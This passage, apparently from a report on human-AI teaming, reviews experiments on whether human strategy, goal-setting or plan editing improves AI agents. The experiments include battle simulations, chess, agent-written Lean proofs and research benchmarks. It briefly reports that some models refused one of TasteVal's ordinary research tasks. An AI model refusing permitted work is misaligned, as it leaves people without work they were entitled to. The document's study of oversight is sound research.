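| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
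| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are out of date, since all nine models are from 2024. Just before publication, the researchers made a preliminary run with the newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which won 26 of 50. The table is still useful for showing where the combination of human strategy and machine planning failed.

The failures came mostly in planning, when the models couldn't turn a good strategy into good orders. The marker test accounts for 51 of the 84 wins, and without it even Sonnet won only 10 of 40 battles. GPT-4o received sensible advice for defending the bridges in ten battles and lost or drew all of them.

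Anne and colleagues attribute the poor results on the weakness test to errors in arithmetic. The models had to work out the enemy groups' positions from long lists of individual coordinates, and they often got them wrong. Llama 3 8B usually failed earlier, because it couldn't write a valid plan.

The researchers also varied the size of the coordination battle from 200 to 4,000 soldiers. The results were too noisy to show whether the success rate changed, though GPT-4o produced more invalid and empty plans as the number of soldiers grew. Sonnet had many draws because its plans left gaps in the front line, and soldiers from both armies ended up waiting in different places. A person watching the screen could probably have fixed that with one more sentence, but HIVE doesn't allow new instructions during a battle.

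### What happened without the player's strategy

For the comparison, Anne and colleagues replaced the player's advice with a general request to study the situation, find a good strategy and write the plan. They again used ten versions and tested Sonnet and GPT-4o on all four battles. The models still received the objective, the map description and the other standard information.

Without the player's advice, Sonnet's wins on the terrain test fell from four to none and GPT-4o's from three to none. On the coordination test, Sonnet's wins fell from two to none, while GPT-4o had failed all ten times even with the advice. On the strategic-points test, Sonnet won three times both with and without the advice, but the median performance of both models was lower without it.

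The researchers conclude that HIVE works better with human help. One caption goes further and states that win rates fell for both models on every test, but their results don't support that. Sonnet's wins on the strategic-points test stayed the same, and GPT-4o started with no wins on any test in the comparison except the terrain test.

With so few battles, some of these differences could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect.

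| Comparison | With advice | Without advice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain, both models | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.008 |
| Terrain, Sonnet | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.09 |
| Terrain, GPT-4o | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Coordination, Sonnet | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |
| Strategic points, Sonnet | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1.00 |

Only the combined terrain result is strong evidence of a difference, and it remains fairly strong after correcting for the four tests in the comparison (the p-value multiplied by four is about 0.03). The coordination result provides almost no evidence. On the strategic-points test, Sonnet won three battles with advice and three without, but this doesn't prove that advice made no difference. With ten battles in each condition, the true win rates could differ by more than 30 percentage points in either direction.

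Even the value of 0.008 assumes that the 40 trials were independent, and they probably weren't. The ten versions of the advice all describe the same route, and both models received the same ten. The trials with advice are therefore closer to one strategy tried many times than to twenty different strategies. The battles without advice may not have been independent either, if each model kept coming up with the same bad plan. The result is good evidence that this advice helped these two models on this map, but much weaker evidence about human strategy in general.

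### Advice, coordinates and permission to avoid a fight

The marker and terrain tests use the same battle, so their results can be combined with those of the unaided runs to compare three levels of human help.

| What the player supplied | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four marked positions | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| A route in words | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 20 |
| No strategy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |

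Going from words to markers made a larger difference than going from nothing to words, and this difference is also unlikely to be luck (p is about 0.0008, on the same assumption of independence). The marked route wasn't identical to the one in words, so it may just have been a better route. But a marker also removes the need to work out which point on the map the player means by "the forest on the left", and placing four markers in the right order is a good part of the operational plan. On this map, then, the player added most by doing some of the work that HIVE was supposed to take over.

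That is partly because the models of 2024 were poor at reading maps. When the researchers replaced the written map description with a picture, performance fell overall. On the strategic-points test, Sonnet won three times with the text, once with the plain picture and twice with a picture that included reference points. A model that reads maps well would need fewer markers, but it might still benefit from being told which route to take.

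The unaided models may have failed the terrain test partly because of their instructions. Anne and colleagues print the full instructions for the bridge-defence battle, which tell the model to use the behaviour for walking past enemies only when the player asks it to ignore them. The players' advice on the terrain test includes that request, but the general request in the unaided runs doesn't. If the same instructions applied on the terrain map, an obedient model working alone lacked permission as well as a strategy, because it had to let 300 spearmen stop and fight when they met the 1,200 enemies guarding the bridge.

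A third condition could separate the two explanations. The player would tell the model that it may ignore enemies but say nothing about the route. If the model started winning, much of the apparent value of human strategy would come from supplying one line missing from the model's instructions. If it kept losing, the route would look more important. The paper doesn't include such a run.

### Where human strategy seemed to matter

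Anne and colleagues explain the pattern by what each battle demands. On the coordination and weakness tests, a model can do moderately well just by sending its soldiers towards the enemy. The terrain and strategic-points tests require it to use the map's features and plan further ahead. This suggests that human strategy helps most when success depends on understanding the map and thinking several steps ahead.

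The terrain result fits this best. The spearmen had to hide in the eastern forest, cross the bridge, turn north into cover, move through the forests in the west and only then head south. The route fails if one leg is badly wrong, and a model that heads straight for the objective will run into the enemy.

Sonnet's results on the strategic-points test fit less well, because that test also depends on the map, yet Sonnet won as often alone. Perhaps the strategy was too easy to find. The map description lists each bridge, and the model knows that the enemy will head for the centre of the camp, so guarding the bridges is an obvious idea. The description also lists the forests, but working out a safe route through them takes several more inferences. If that is right, advice adds little when the model can reach the same idea from information it already has, even if the task involves a map. For example,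 a rescue coordinator who tells forty drones to search every stream on the map may add less than one who knows which way a tired hiker with a bad knee would turn.

This hypothesis is drawn from a handful of wins, and the experiment did not test it. A proper test would vary the number of steps and the difficulty of the map separately. It would also need newer models, because models have become better at planning several steps ahead. Later experiments on human strategy give a better idea of whether the advantage lasts.

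### What the comparison leaves out

The "human" in these results is a set of prompts that the researchers wrote in advance, and no participants played the game. The researchers knew the maps, had programmed the enemy's behaviour and had designed each battle to be winnable. A newcomer would probably give worse advice, at least at first. The results therefore show what well-informed advice can do, but are weak evidence of how much the average player would contribute.

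The player made mistakes too, sending the spearmen to the south-east corner in several versions of the terrain prompt when the route required the south-west. GPT-4o won with one of these versions because it corrected the mistake in its plan and used the south-western forest. But the researchers never gave the models a deliberately bad strategy, so the experiment can't show how often a model would follow one to defeat.

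Anne and colleagues also didn't measure how a person plays without a language model, so the experiment can show that the player helped the model but can't establish complementarity. They suggest that telling the system to cover all the bridges can be faster than giving the orders with a mouse, which is plausible with 700 soldiers, but they didn't time anyone doing it.

The measure of success is also narrow. On the terrain test, a plan succeeds if one spearman out of 300 reaches the objective, even if the other 299 die. That may be acceptable in a game, but someone leading real rescue teams would presumably object. An overseer who rejected such a plan would lower the benchmark score but improve the outcome.

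Finally, the player gives advice only once and can't change anything after the battle starts, and HIVE never asks the model for a second plan. The experiment may therefore underestimate what a person could add by correcting a plan or reacting to surprises. It may also overestimate the quality of the advice a typical person would give at the start. The researchers propose letting the player review the plan before it runs, which is a separate kind of oversight with its own evidence.

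### Later work by the same group

The same seven researchers used simulated battles again the following year, but without a human commander or a language model. In *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) let a search program improve the behaviour trees. The program changes trees at random, keeps those that do well or behave in a new way, and alternates between the two armies so that each has to adapt to the other. A typical run lasted 20 generations of 100,000 simulated battles each.

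In one run, more and more of the red army's trees targeted the weakest enemy archer, and the blue army's trees increasingly healed their archers in response. Nobody had programmed either tactic as a whole. People contributed by choosing and writing the basic actions and conditions from which the program built the trees, and by defining success.

The best trees came from runs without a preference for small size. The researchers had expected that they could favour smaller trees, which are easier for people to read, without making them worse at fighting. They think pruning removed parts that were useless at first but could later have become the basis for better tactics. HIVE's five short trees are easy to understand, but a system that searches for the most effective behaviour may produce something harder for a person to check.

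## Whether human strategy still helps as models improve

The HIVE experiments used models from 2024, so they can't show whether a person's strategy still helps the much stronger models that followed. Chess is the best-known case of people teaming up with programs that kept improving, and the human contribution there eventually shrank to almost nothing.

### Teams of people and programs in chess

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a chess program during games. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without programs a month earlier. Kasparov explained in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the programs did the short-range calculation for both players, which cancelled his advantage in calculating and let them concentrate on strategy.

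A 2005 online chess tournament allowed any mix of people and programs. Grandmasters with strong computers entered, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in directing the programs to look deeply at the right positions. He concluded that a weaker player with a machine could beat a stronger player with a machine by having a better way of working with it.

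People could help because the programs of that time searched millions of continuations but scored the position at the end of each with fairly crude hand-written rules. A person could recognise a position that the program had scored wrongly, or tell it to spend more time on a promising move.

Programs gradually lost that weakness. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess from only the rules by playing against itself, played 100 games against the leading program, Stockfish, and lost none. In 2020, Stockfish began using a neural network to judge positions. It is hard to say when human partners stopped helping, because the teams in these tournaments also differed in their computers and programs. The change is clearest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. Almost every game between leading players now ends in a draw.

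The break-even error rate for reviewing an AI's output explains part of this. When a program hardly ever errs, a person who overrules it will usually replace a good move with a worse one. Chess results also have an upper limit, since good play by both sides apparently leads to a draw. Once a program can hold a draw against anyone, no partner can improve its results much. Medical research and disaster relief have no apparent limit of this kind.

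Chess is also a task where we would expect people to become unnecessary early, because the goal never changes and the program sees the whole board. A chess player has no information that the program lacks, unlike a rescue coordinator who knows about a hiker's bad knee.

### Strategy for robots, elections and small armies

An expert's advice made no clear difference to a team of simulated robots in *SayCoNav* (Rajvanshi, Sahu and colleagues, 2025). Three robots searched a house for three objects, such as a laptop, a tomato and a spoon. One robot was fast, one had an arm that could open a fridge, and one had a high-resolution camera. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, wrote the team's strategy, and each robot then used the same model to plan its own steps.

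A human expert reviewed the model's strategy and added two rules. Robots should stay out of rooms that another robot was searching, unless no other rooms were left, and they should remember which doors they had just used and try different ones. Across 50 simulated houses, the robots succeeded 90 percent of the time with either version. Successful searches took 299 seconds on average with the model's strategy and 310 with the expert's revision.

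Coordination mattered a lot. Three robots with the same skills took 537 seconds when an older system controlled each of them independently. But the model's strategy was good enough that the expert's two rules didn't visibly improve it.

The test can't rule out a moderate benefit. With 50 houses, the true success rates could differ by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The model's strategy already included some human advice, because the researchers had broken the task into steps and put tips in the prompt. The expert's rules dealt with duplicated searching, but most failures happened when a small object was inside a closed container, such as a pencil in a box. To find it, the robot with the arm and the robot with the camera had to work closely together. An expert who had studied those failures might have given more useful advice.

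People did better than language models in a game that depends on anticipating other players. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide limited resources among several contests at the same time. In their version, the players are candidates who each distribute 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match.

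The obvious plan of making about 11 trips to every state loses eight states to one against an opponent who gives up one state and makes 12 trips to each of the others. A player who expects that reply can give up a second state, and so on. In the tournament with equal numbers of human and machine entries, the winner put 90 trips into five states and spread the other ten over the remaining four. About 48 percent of the human entries concentrated on five states, compared with 19 percent of the models' entries. The models more often chose a nearly equal split.

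That tournament had 207 entries from people and 207 from 26 models, and every entry played every other. People took the top ten places, but the averages were close, at 4.63 states per match for people and 4.37 for the models.

The result also depended heavily on which models took part. The total number of points in such a tournament is fixed, so we can calculate from the models' scores that the human entries averaged about 238 out of a possible 413. The four best models beat that average, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 294, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268 on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, averaged 67. The best human strategies were still clearly ahead of all the models, and even the tenth-placed one scored 340.

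The models had to answer a single prompt without feedback, while participants could think until the deadline. An agent today could write a program that plays thousands of possible strategies against each other before choosing one, which would be a very different test. Dagaev and colleagues note that other prompts, repeated attempts or feedback could change the result.

A person won more decisively in a fighting game, against programs that were not language models. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) trained teams of five units by reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Each unit had its own strengths and one powerful ability that recharged slowly. The game's lead developer, controlling all five units, beat the strongest trained team 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1.

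The expert and the trained team differed in their timing. The expert used 89 percent of the powerful abilities within four turns of a teammate's, so that several hit the enemy together. The trained team did this with 57 percent, close to the roughly 60 percent that random timing would have given. The team ran its network separately for each unit, so a joint attack required five separate decisions to coincide, while the expert planned the attack as a whole. A single program controlling all five units might have had the same advantage as the expert.

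The game's designer played these three games, with unlimited time for every move, against an opponent that had trained for about four hours on one graphics card. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the much more complicated game Dota 2 in 2019, had trained for ten months on large clusters of computers. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a person could add to the best available system.

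The expert also played three games as one unit alongside four trained agents, against a different trained team. The expert's team won two, but its margins were within the range that the agents achieved without the expert. The expert rated the fluency of the teamwork at 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The agents couldn't take instructions from the expert and didn't adapt to what the expert did. With so few games this is only suggestive, but good strategic judgement may be worth little to someone who can't pass it on to their team.

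Hawili and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, without step-by-step reasoning or memory of earlier turns. It won none of its 90 games against the nine strongest programs. Almost all its moves were legal, but its units rarely attacked and never combined to defeat an enemy. A larger model with memory could do much better, so this result doesn't establish a lasting human advantage in coordination either.

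### Two proofs of the same theorem

In 2026, Anthropic had two groups of agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A researcher occasionally steered the first group but not the second. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995, states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2.

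Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September, describes the first run. Martin and colleagues, who described the team with one lead and 999 helpers, reported the second run in November.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
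| Text the agents wrote | About 6 billion tokens (word fragments) | A third as much |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | A seventh as long |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform made for such proofs | A general-purpose database and shared code storage |
| Steering during the run | Occasional comments from a researcher | None |

The second team had more agents, a newer model and different tools, and it could use results from the first run, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents did better because the researcher left them alone. The second team finished in 28.7 hours rather than 11 days because many more agents worked at once. It used 28,700 agent-hours, while the first team used at most about 26,000, if "dozens" of agents means fewer than a hundred. The second team also used fewer tokens, which is better evidence of greater efficiency, but any of the other differences between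 the runs could have caused that.

The first run also had little human steering to remove. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. For example, Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, told the agents that one construction sounded "high priority" and that they should finish another part soon.

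People probably influenced the first run more by changing how the agents worked together. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The effort succeeded after the team moved the agents to Prove2Me, which Peng and his collaborators had designed. Prove2Me keeps a map of which statements depend on which, so an agent can see what is ready to work on.

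The second team didn't have Prove2Me, but people had again prepared the ground. They supplied:

- 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line description;
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the proof;
- the definitions that the statements use;
- 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first run had already proved; and
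- the division into one lead and 999 helpers.

The 59 milestones are a large part of a strategy, because knowing which intermediate results to aim for solves much of the problem of dividing up such a proof. The sketch and the milestones may have replaced the researcher's occasional comments and contributed considerably more than those comments had.

When about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or computing power. The human team solved this for the second run by giving each agent its own small virtual machine. The system also sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained, each encouraging it to keep going.

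The most important strategic input to both runs was Wiles's proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading his own project to formalise the theorem, compiled and checked the first run's code. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he writes that the code faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and, as far as he can tell, adds nothing to it. The agents still had to fill in an enormous number of steps and sometimes work out for themselves how to reach an intermediate result. But neither run tested whether agents could find the overall strategy for a proof that nobody had written.

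To measure the effect of steering, Anthropic would have to run two agent teams of the same size with the same model, tools and starting material, and let a researcher comment on only one team's work. It would need several runs of each kind, because one team might be lucky. The two published runs do show that people can supply their strategy before the agents start and the agents can then finish a very long task without further direction.

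### Choosing experiments

Strategy and execution are hard to separate in the Fermat runs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for AI research, separates them by comparing language models with human experts at designing experiments, while the same coding agent carries out the experiments for both.

The person or model being tested is called the Researcher. It receives a problem, such as improving the data used to train a language model, and describes an experiment in general terms. The coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code. It draws conclusions from the report and designs the next experiment. This cycle repeats until the Researcher has used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. Someone who is good at choosing experiments but bad at programming can therefore do well.

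Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before starting. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best human attempt on each was used for comparison. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

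The main measure is how much computing time a Researcher needs to reach a given result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. This figure compares the average of all the model's attempts with the best human attempt on each task, which makes the result more impressive. However, the model refused one of the eight tasks, which the researchers treated as missing data. Comparing it with the experts on only the other seven gave almost the same multiplier, 2.25.

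Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, measured without regard to computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no acceleration. Their speed at reaching expert-level results is improving much faster than their ability to exceed those results.

This is fairly direct evidence about the division of labour that HIVE assumed. On these tasks, replacing the human strategist with the best model improved the results. But each Researcher worked on the strategy alone, so TasteVal can't show whether an expert and Opus 5.5 designing experiments together would do better than the model by itself.

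The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, whose multiplier was 1.68 on the seven tasks it attempted, rarely repeated an experiment. A person might help such a model just by asking whether an improvement was real, without designing any experiments. This would need testing, because the same advice could perhaps be written into the model's instructions.

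People and models differed less in originality than one might expect. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by how new their ideas were. Every component in them already existed in the literature, and the same was true of the experts' submissions. Most of the experts' work combined existing methods, and 8 percent of it changed the structure of one. The tasks may not have required anything more original in 40 hours of computing time.

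The tasks also had quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. In a further experiment with four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the model and gave it only a description of the aim. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts didn't try this harder version, so it isn't clear whether people would regain the lead when progress is hard to measure.

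### Choosing the means and choosing the goal

In all of these comparisons, somebody had already set the goal. The players had to win, the robots had to find the spoon, and the researchers had to raise a score. Strategy was a means to that goal. Many people accept that machines may become better at choosing the means but expect that people will always choose the goals.

Whether something is a goal or a means, however, depends on who is doing the work. Proving one of the 59 milestones was a goal for the helper that received it and a means for the lead agent. Similarly, a company's management may decide to enter a new market to raise profits, but entering the market is the goal for the team that has to do it. As agents take on longer tasks, they will choose more of the intermediate goals that people used to set.

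Picking a research project falls between the two, and models do less well at it than at designing experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the preferences of experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77 percent of the time.

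That gap doesn't prove that the researchers choose better projects, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. The benchmark measures agreement with people, so it counts a model as wrong even if the model noticed something they missed. The researchers, unlike the models, also discussed their disagreements in pairs before giving their final scores. Their estimated agreement before discussion was only 53 percent. A reader of *TASTE* asked on LessWrong whether people had agreed more than chance only after talking, and the reply was yes. Choosing what to work on is hard for people too, and a short conversation with a colleague may improve their judgement considerably.

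Some goals are right partly because the people affected have chosen them. This is a better reason for people to keep choosing goals than their skill at it, which models could surpass as they did in chess. Suppose a village must decide whether to protect its school or its old church from a flood. A model might predict the vote correctly, perhaps better than the mayor could, but the villagers would still have a reasonable complaint if it acted on its prediction without asking them.

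This argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't guarantee that people will keep deciding. They can give up the choice without noticing, by accepting whatever goals the agents propose. Models also already refuse some goals, as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both did with a TasteVal task.

Choosing goals well also requires knowing what is achievable, and people may lose that knowledge when they no longer do the work themselves. On the fifth morning of the first Fermat run, the agents estimated in their shared plan that one major part of the proof would take another one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. Even the agents doing the work had badly underestimated how quickly they could finish it. A manager who learned how long such projects take when people did them might never suggest a goal that agents could now reach in a day.

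Setting the goal can be indispensable even when it takes very little time. The person's only formal contribution to the first Fermat proof was a single line, but the agents couldn't have started without some statement of what to prove. The value of setting a goal is also hard to measure, because agents without one produce no result for comparison. An experimenter can compare two people's choices of goal only by deciding what a good choice would be.

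Buzzard's reaction to the proof shows why the goal matters. He congratulated Anthropic and was excited about what the proof meant for checking mathematics, but he had already been 99.9 percent sure the existing proof of the theorem was sound. His own project also aims to add basic objects of modern number theory to Lean's library and to create a document where people can explore the modern proof. The agents followed an older proof, and most of their 13 million lines aren't in a form the library would accept, so reaching Anthropic's goal even faster wouldn't have given him either.

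## Reviewing and changing a plan before the agents act

Once agents have a goal, they usually write a plan. A person who reads the plan can correct mistakes before the agents waste work on them, but may also spoil a good plan or approve a bad one.

### Ways to change a plan

An edit can be anything from correcting one word to asking for a completely new plan. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, classify edits by three features:

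- **mode**: the person describes the change in words or alters the plan directly;
- **scope**: the change concerns the whole plan or a selected part;
- **level**: a low-level edit adds, changes or deletes one step or link, while a high-level edit combines several such changes, for example by splitting a step in two.

The AMBIPOM prototype shows the plan as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Each box is a step and lists the task, the agent that will do it, the information needed and the result produced. An arrow means that one step uses another's result. GPT-4o writes the plan, and four agents carry it out. They specialise in mathematics, code, web searches and common-sense questions.

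| Edit | What it costs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in words for a new version of the whole plan | Little effort to write, but the person has to reread everything | Any step may change |
| Select some steps and ask in words for a new version of those | The person has to select the right steps | The new steps may not fit the rest |
| Change a step or arrow by hand | The most work | Nothing else adapts to the change |
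| Have the model merge or split selected steps | One click | The model may divide or combine the work badly |

When a person asks for a change to selected steps, the model receives only those steps and the inputs and outputs that connect them to the rest of the plan. Zeyu He and colleagues left out everything else because irrelevant details can lead the model to break the required format.

### When one step changes

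Suppose the rescue coordinator's lead agent has written a four-step plan for searching the streams. The coordinator has already added one section of stream by hand because it isn't on the map. She then notices that trees hide much of the ground, so she changes step 2 to have the drones fly lower and more slowly.

| Step | Task | Original result | Result needed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
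| 1 | List the sections of stream | 12 sections, including the one she added | The same |
| 2 | Work out the flying time for each section | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3 | Assign drones, whose batteries last 25 minutes | One drone per section | Two drones per section, one after the other |
| 4 | Decide when to start on the ridges | After 20 minutes | After 40 minutes |

If she changes step 2 by hand, step 3 still sends one drone to each section, and every drone runs out of power with 15 minutes of searching left. The same thing happens if she asks the model to rewrite only step 2, because the model isn't given step 3. A check that the steps fit together wouldn't catch the problem, because the new step 2 still produces a flying time, which is the input step 3 needs.

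If she selects steps 2 to 4, the model has what it needs to repair all three, and step 1 stays as it was. She can also ask for a new version of the whole plan, but the model will then rewrite step 1 too. If it takes its list of streams from the map again, the section she added will disappear, and she will notice only if she rereads a step she had no reason to change.

### How well the model repairs a plan

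To measure how reliably a model makes such repairs, Zeyu He and colleagues took 200 correct plans and damaged them in various ways, for example by removing a step. This gave 1,150 broken plans, each with an instruction for undoing the damage. For 250 of them, all based on school mathematics problems, the researchers also ran the repaired plan and checked the answer. These are the percentages of right answers:

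| Repair | Whole plan rewritten | Selected steps rewritten | Selected steps rewritten, whole plan visible | Model lists single edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | 86 | 13 | 38 | 27 |
| Change a step's description | 86 | 90 | 88 | 91 |
| Change a step's agent | 86 | 80 | 72 | 86 |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86 | 86 | 90 | 37 |
| Merge parallel steps | 76 | 2 | 40 | 17 |

Rewriting the whole plan worked best overall, getting 84 percent right. The other methods did about as well when the repair stayed within one step, but much worse when it changed what other steps had to do. The figures for single edits are too favourable because they leave out 53 lists that contained an impossible edit. If those count as failures, that method's overall score drops from 55 to about 44 percent.

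As in the rescue example, whether a plan fitted together was a poor guide to whether it would work. Almost all the rewrites that merged parallel steps fitted back into the plan, but only 2 percent of the mathematics plans then gave the right answer. Letting the model change the connections around the selected steps lowered the overall score for rewriting them from 54 to 19 percent.

Rewriting the whole plan changed between 0 and 2.7 percent of the steps that should have stayed the same, depending on the repair, though some of those changes may have been harmless. This risk is small in a short plan. At a rate of 2 percent, however, each rewrite of a 100-step plan would change about two steps that nobody had asked to change, and several rewrites could undo quite a few of a person's earlier corrections.

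The researchers had deliberately damaged these plans. When they asked three models to write plans for the 200 problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 bad plans, GPT-4o mini 28 and GPT-5 mini 5. They had a stronger model play the user and try to repair 51 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's plans. According to the reported success rates, feedback on the whole plan fixed 20 and feedback on selected steps fixed one. The faults were often spread across the plan, so there was no single part to select.

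The drop from 67 bad plans to 5 also makes review less likely to be worthwhile. If 5 of 200 plans are bad, a reviewer who repairs half of the bad ones does more harm than good if they also spoil more than about 1.3 percent of the good ones. Harder problems would presumably leave more bad plans to repair.

### How people used AMBIPOM

In the user study, 13 people at an industrial research lab each worked on eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. They started from plans that could contain errors. For half the questions they had all of AMBIPOM's features, and for the other half they had a simpler version that offered only basic manual edits and requests that applied to the whole plan.

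The extra features didn't improve the results. Participants got 71 percent of the answers right with the simpler version and 64 percent with the full one, a difference of four answers out of 52, which could easily be luck. Both versions took just over eight minutes on average. However, participants found editing by hand less mentally demanding when they could also merge and split steps.

Most participants combined several kinds of edit, typically asking the model in words for a large change and then fixing details by hand. One participant compared whole-plan rewriting to rolling dice and avoided it for fear that it would "blow up" the plan. The benchmark results suggest this fear was exaggerated for short plans, at least when the instructions are precise, as participants' instructions usually were. Participants told the model exactly what to change in 169 of their 178 messages, and described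 a problem and left the solution to the model in the other nine.

Ten participants inspected the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. Many checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted anything that looked plausible. Zeyu He and colleagues report that trust in the model rose from 3.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, but the earlier question was about information from language models in general and the later one was about merging and splitting steps, so the two scores aren't really comparable.

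### When edits helped and when they did harm

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which edits made correct plans worse. The researchers gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some participants could edit the agent's plan and others couldn't. Separately, some could correct the agent's actions while it worked. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked the outcome. The table shows only the groups that couldn't correct the agent's actions, so any difference comes from editing the plan.

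| Task | Plan rating, unedited | Plan rating, editing allowed | Right outcomes, unedited | Right outcomes, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

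Only two changes in outcomes were statistically clear, the gain on the currency task and the loss on the alarm task. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always skipped one. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but most didn't. The alarm plan was already correct, so editing could only make it worse.

Participants couldn't tell the good plans from the bad ones. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 87 percent said they trusted the three correct plans to produce a correct outcome, and about 87 percent said the same of the three flawed ones. All six plans were neatly numbered and seemed to cover the task. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

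A correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct result. The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Of 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 had a wrong outcome. When people could also correct the agent's actions, the success rate for the trip rose to about 22 percent.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is old, and a current model would make fewer of these mistakes. But participants in the experiment could also help only by finding errors, because the task description already included every requirement and left them no preferences or private knowledge to add.

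Co-planning is more likely to help when the user knows something the agent doesn't. For example, an agent might plan to look for a laptop charger on Amazon when the user knows that only the manufacturer sells it. Mozannar and colleagues expected that co-planning in Magentic-UI could clear up vague requests, draw on the user's knowledge and planning skill, and make the agents easier to follow later.

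One test of how much a user's knowledge helps Magentic-UI used 162 questions that require web searches and other tools. A language model played the user. It received a human-written solution plan for each question and was told not to reveal the answer. Magentic-UI answered 30.3 percent of the questions correctly by itself and 51.9 percent with this simulated user.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from editing the plan, because the simulated user also gave advice during the run and supplied the final answer in 18 percent of cases. Those answers could account for most of the improvement. Real users also rarely have a solution plan at hand.

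When Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, seven of them edited plans to include their preferences. The agents couldn't have supplied these preferences alone, although the study didn't measure whether the edits led to better results. Three participants were disappointed that the agents hadn't adopted their changes.

People can also see faults that a robot misses in a plan for a physical task. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), users corrected a robot's cleaning plan in ordinary language. All of them got a working plan, after 2.4 rounds on average.

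A user may not need to read the whole plan to contribute such knowledge. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which the agent checks its plan for important choices that the user hasn't settled, and asks about them before starting any work that depends on the answers. This would help with preferences, but not with a mistake that the agent doesn't recognise as a choice.

### Why developers felt they had little control

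The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 did much of their oversight before the agents started. All of them used software agents for work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Their four kinds of oversight work looked like this in practice:

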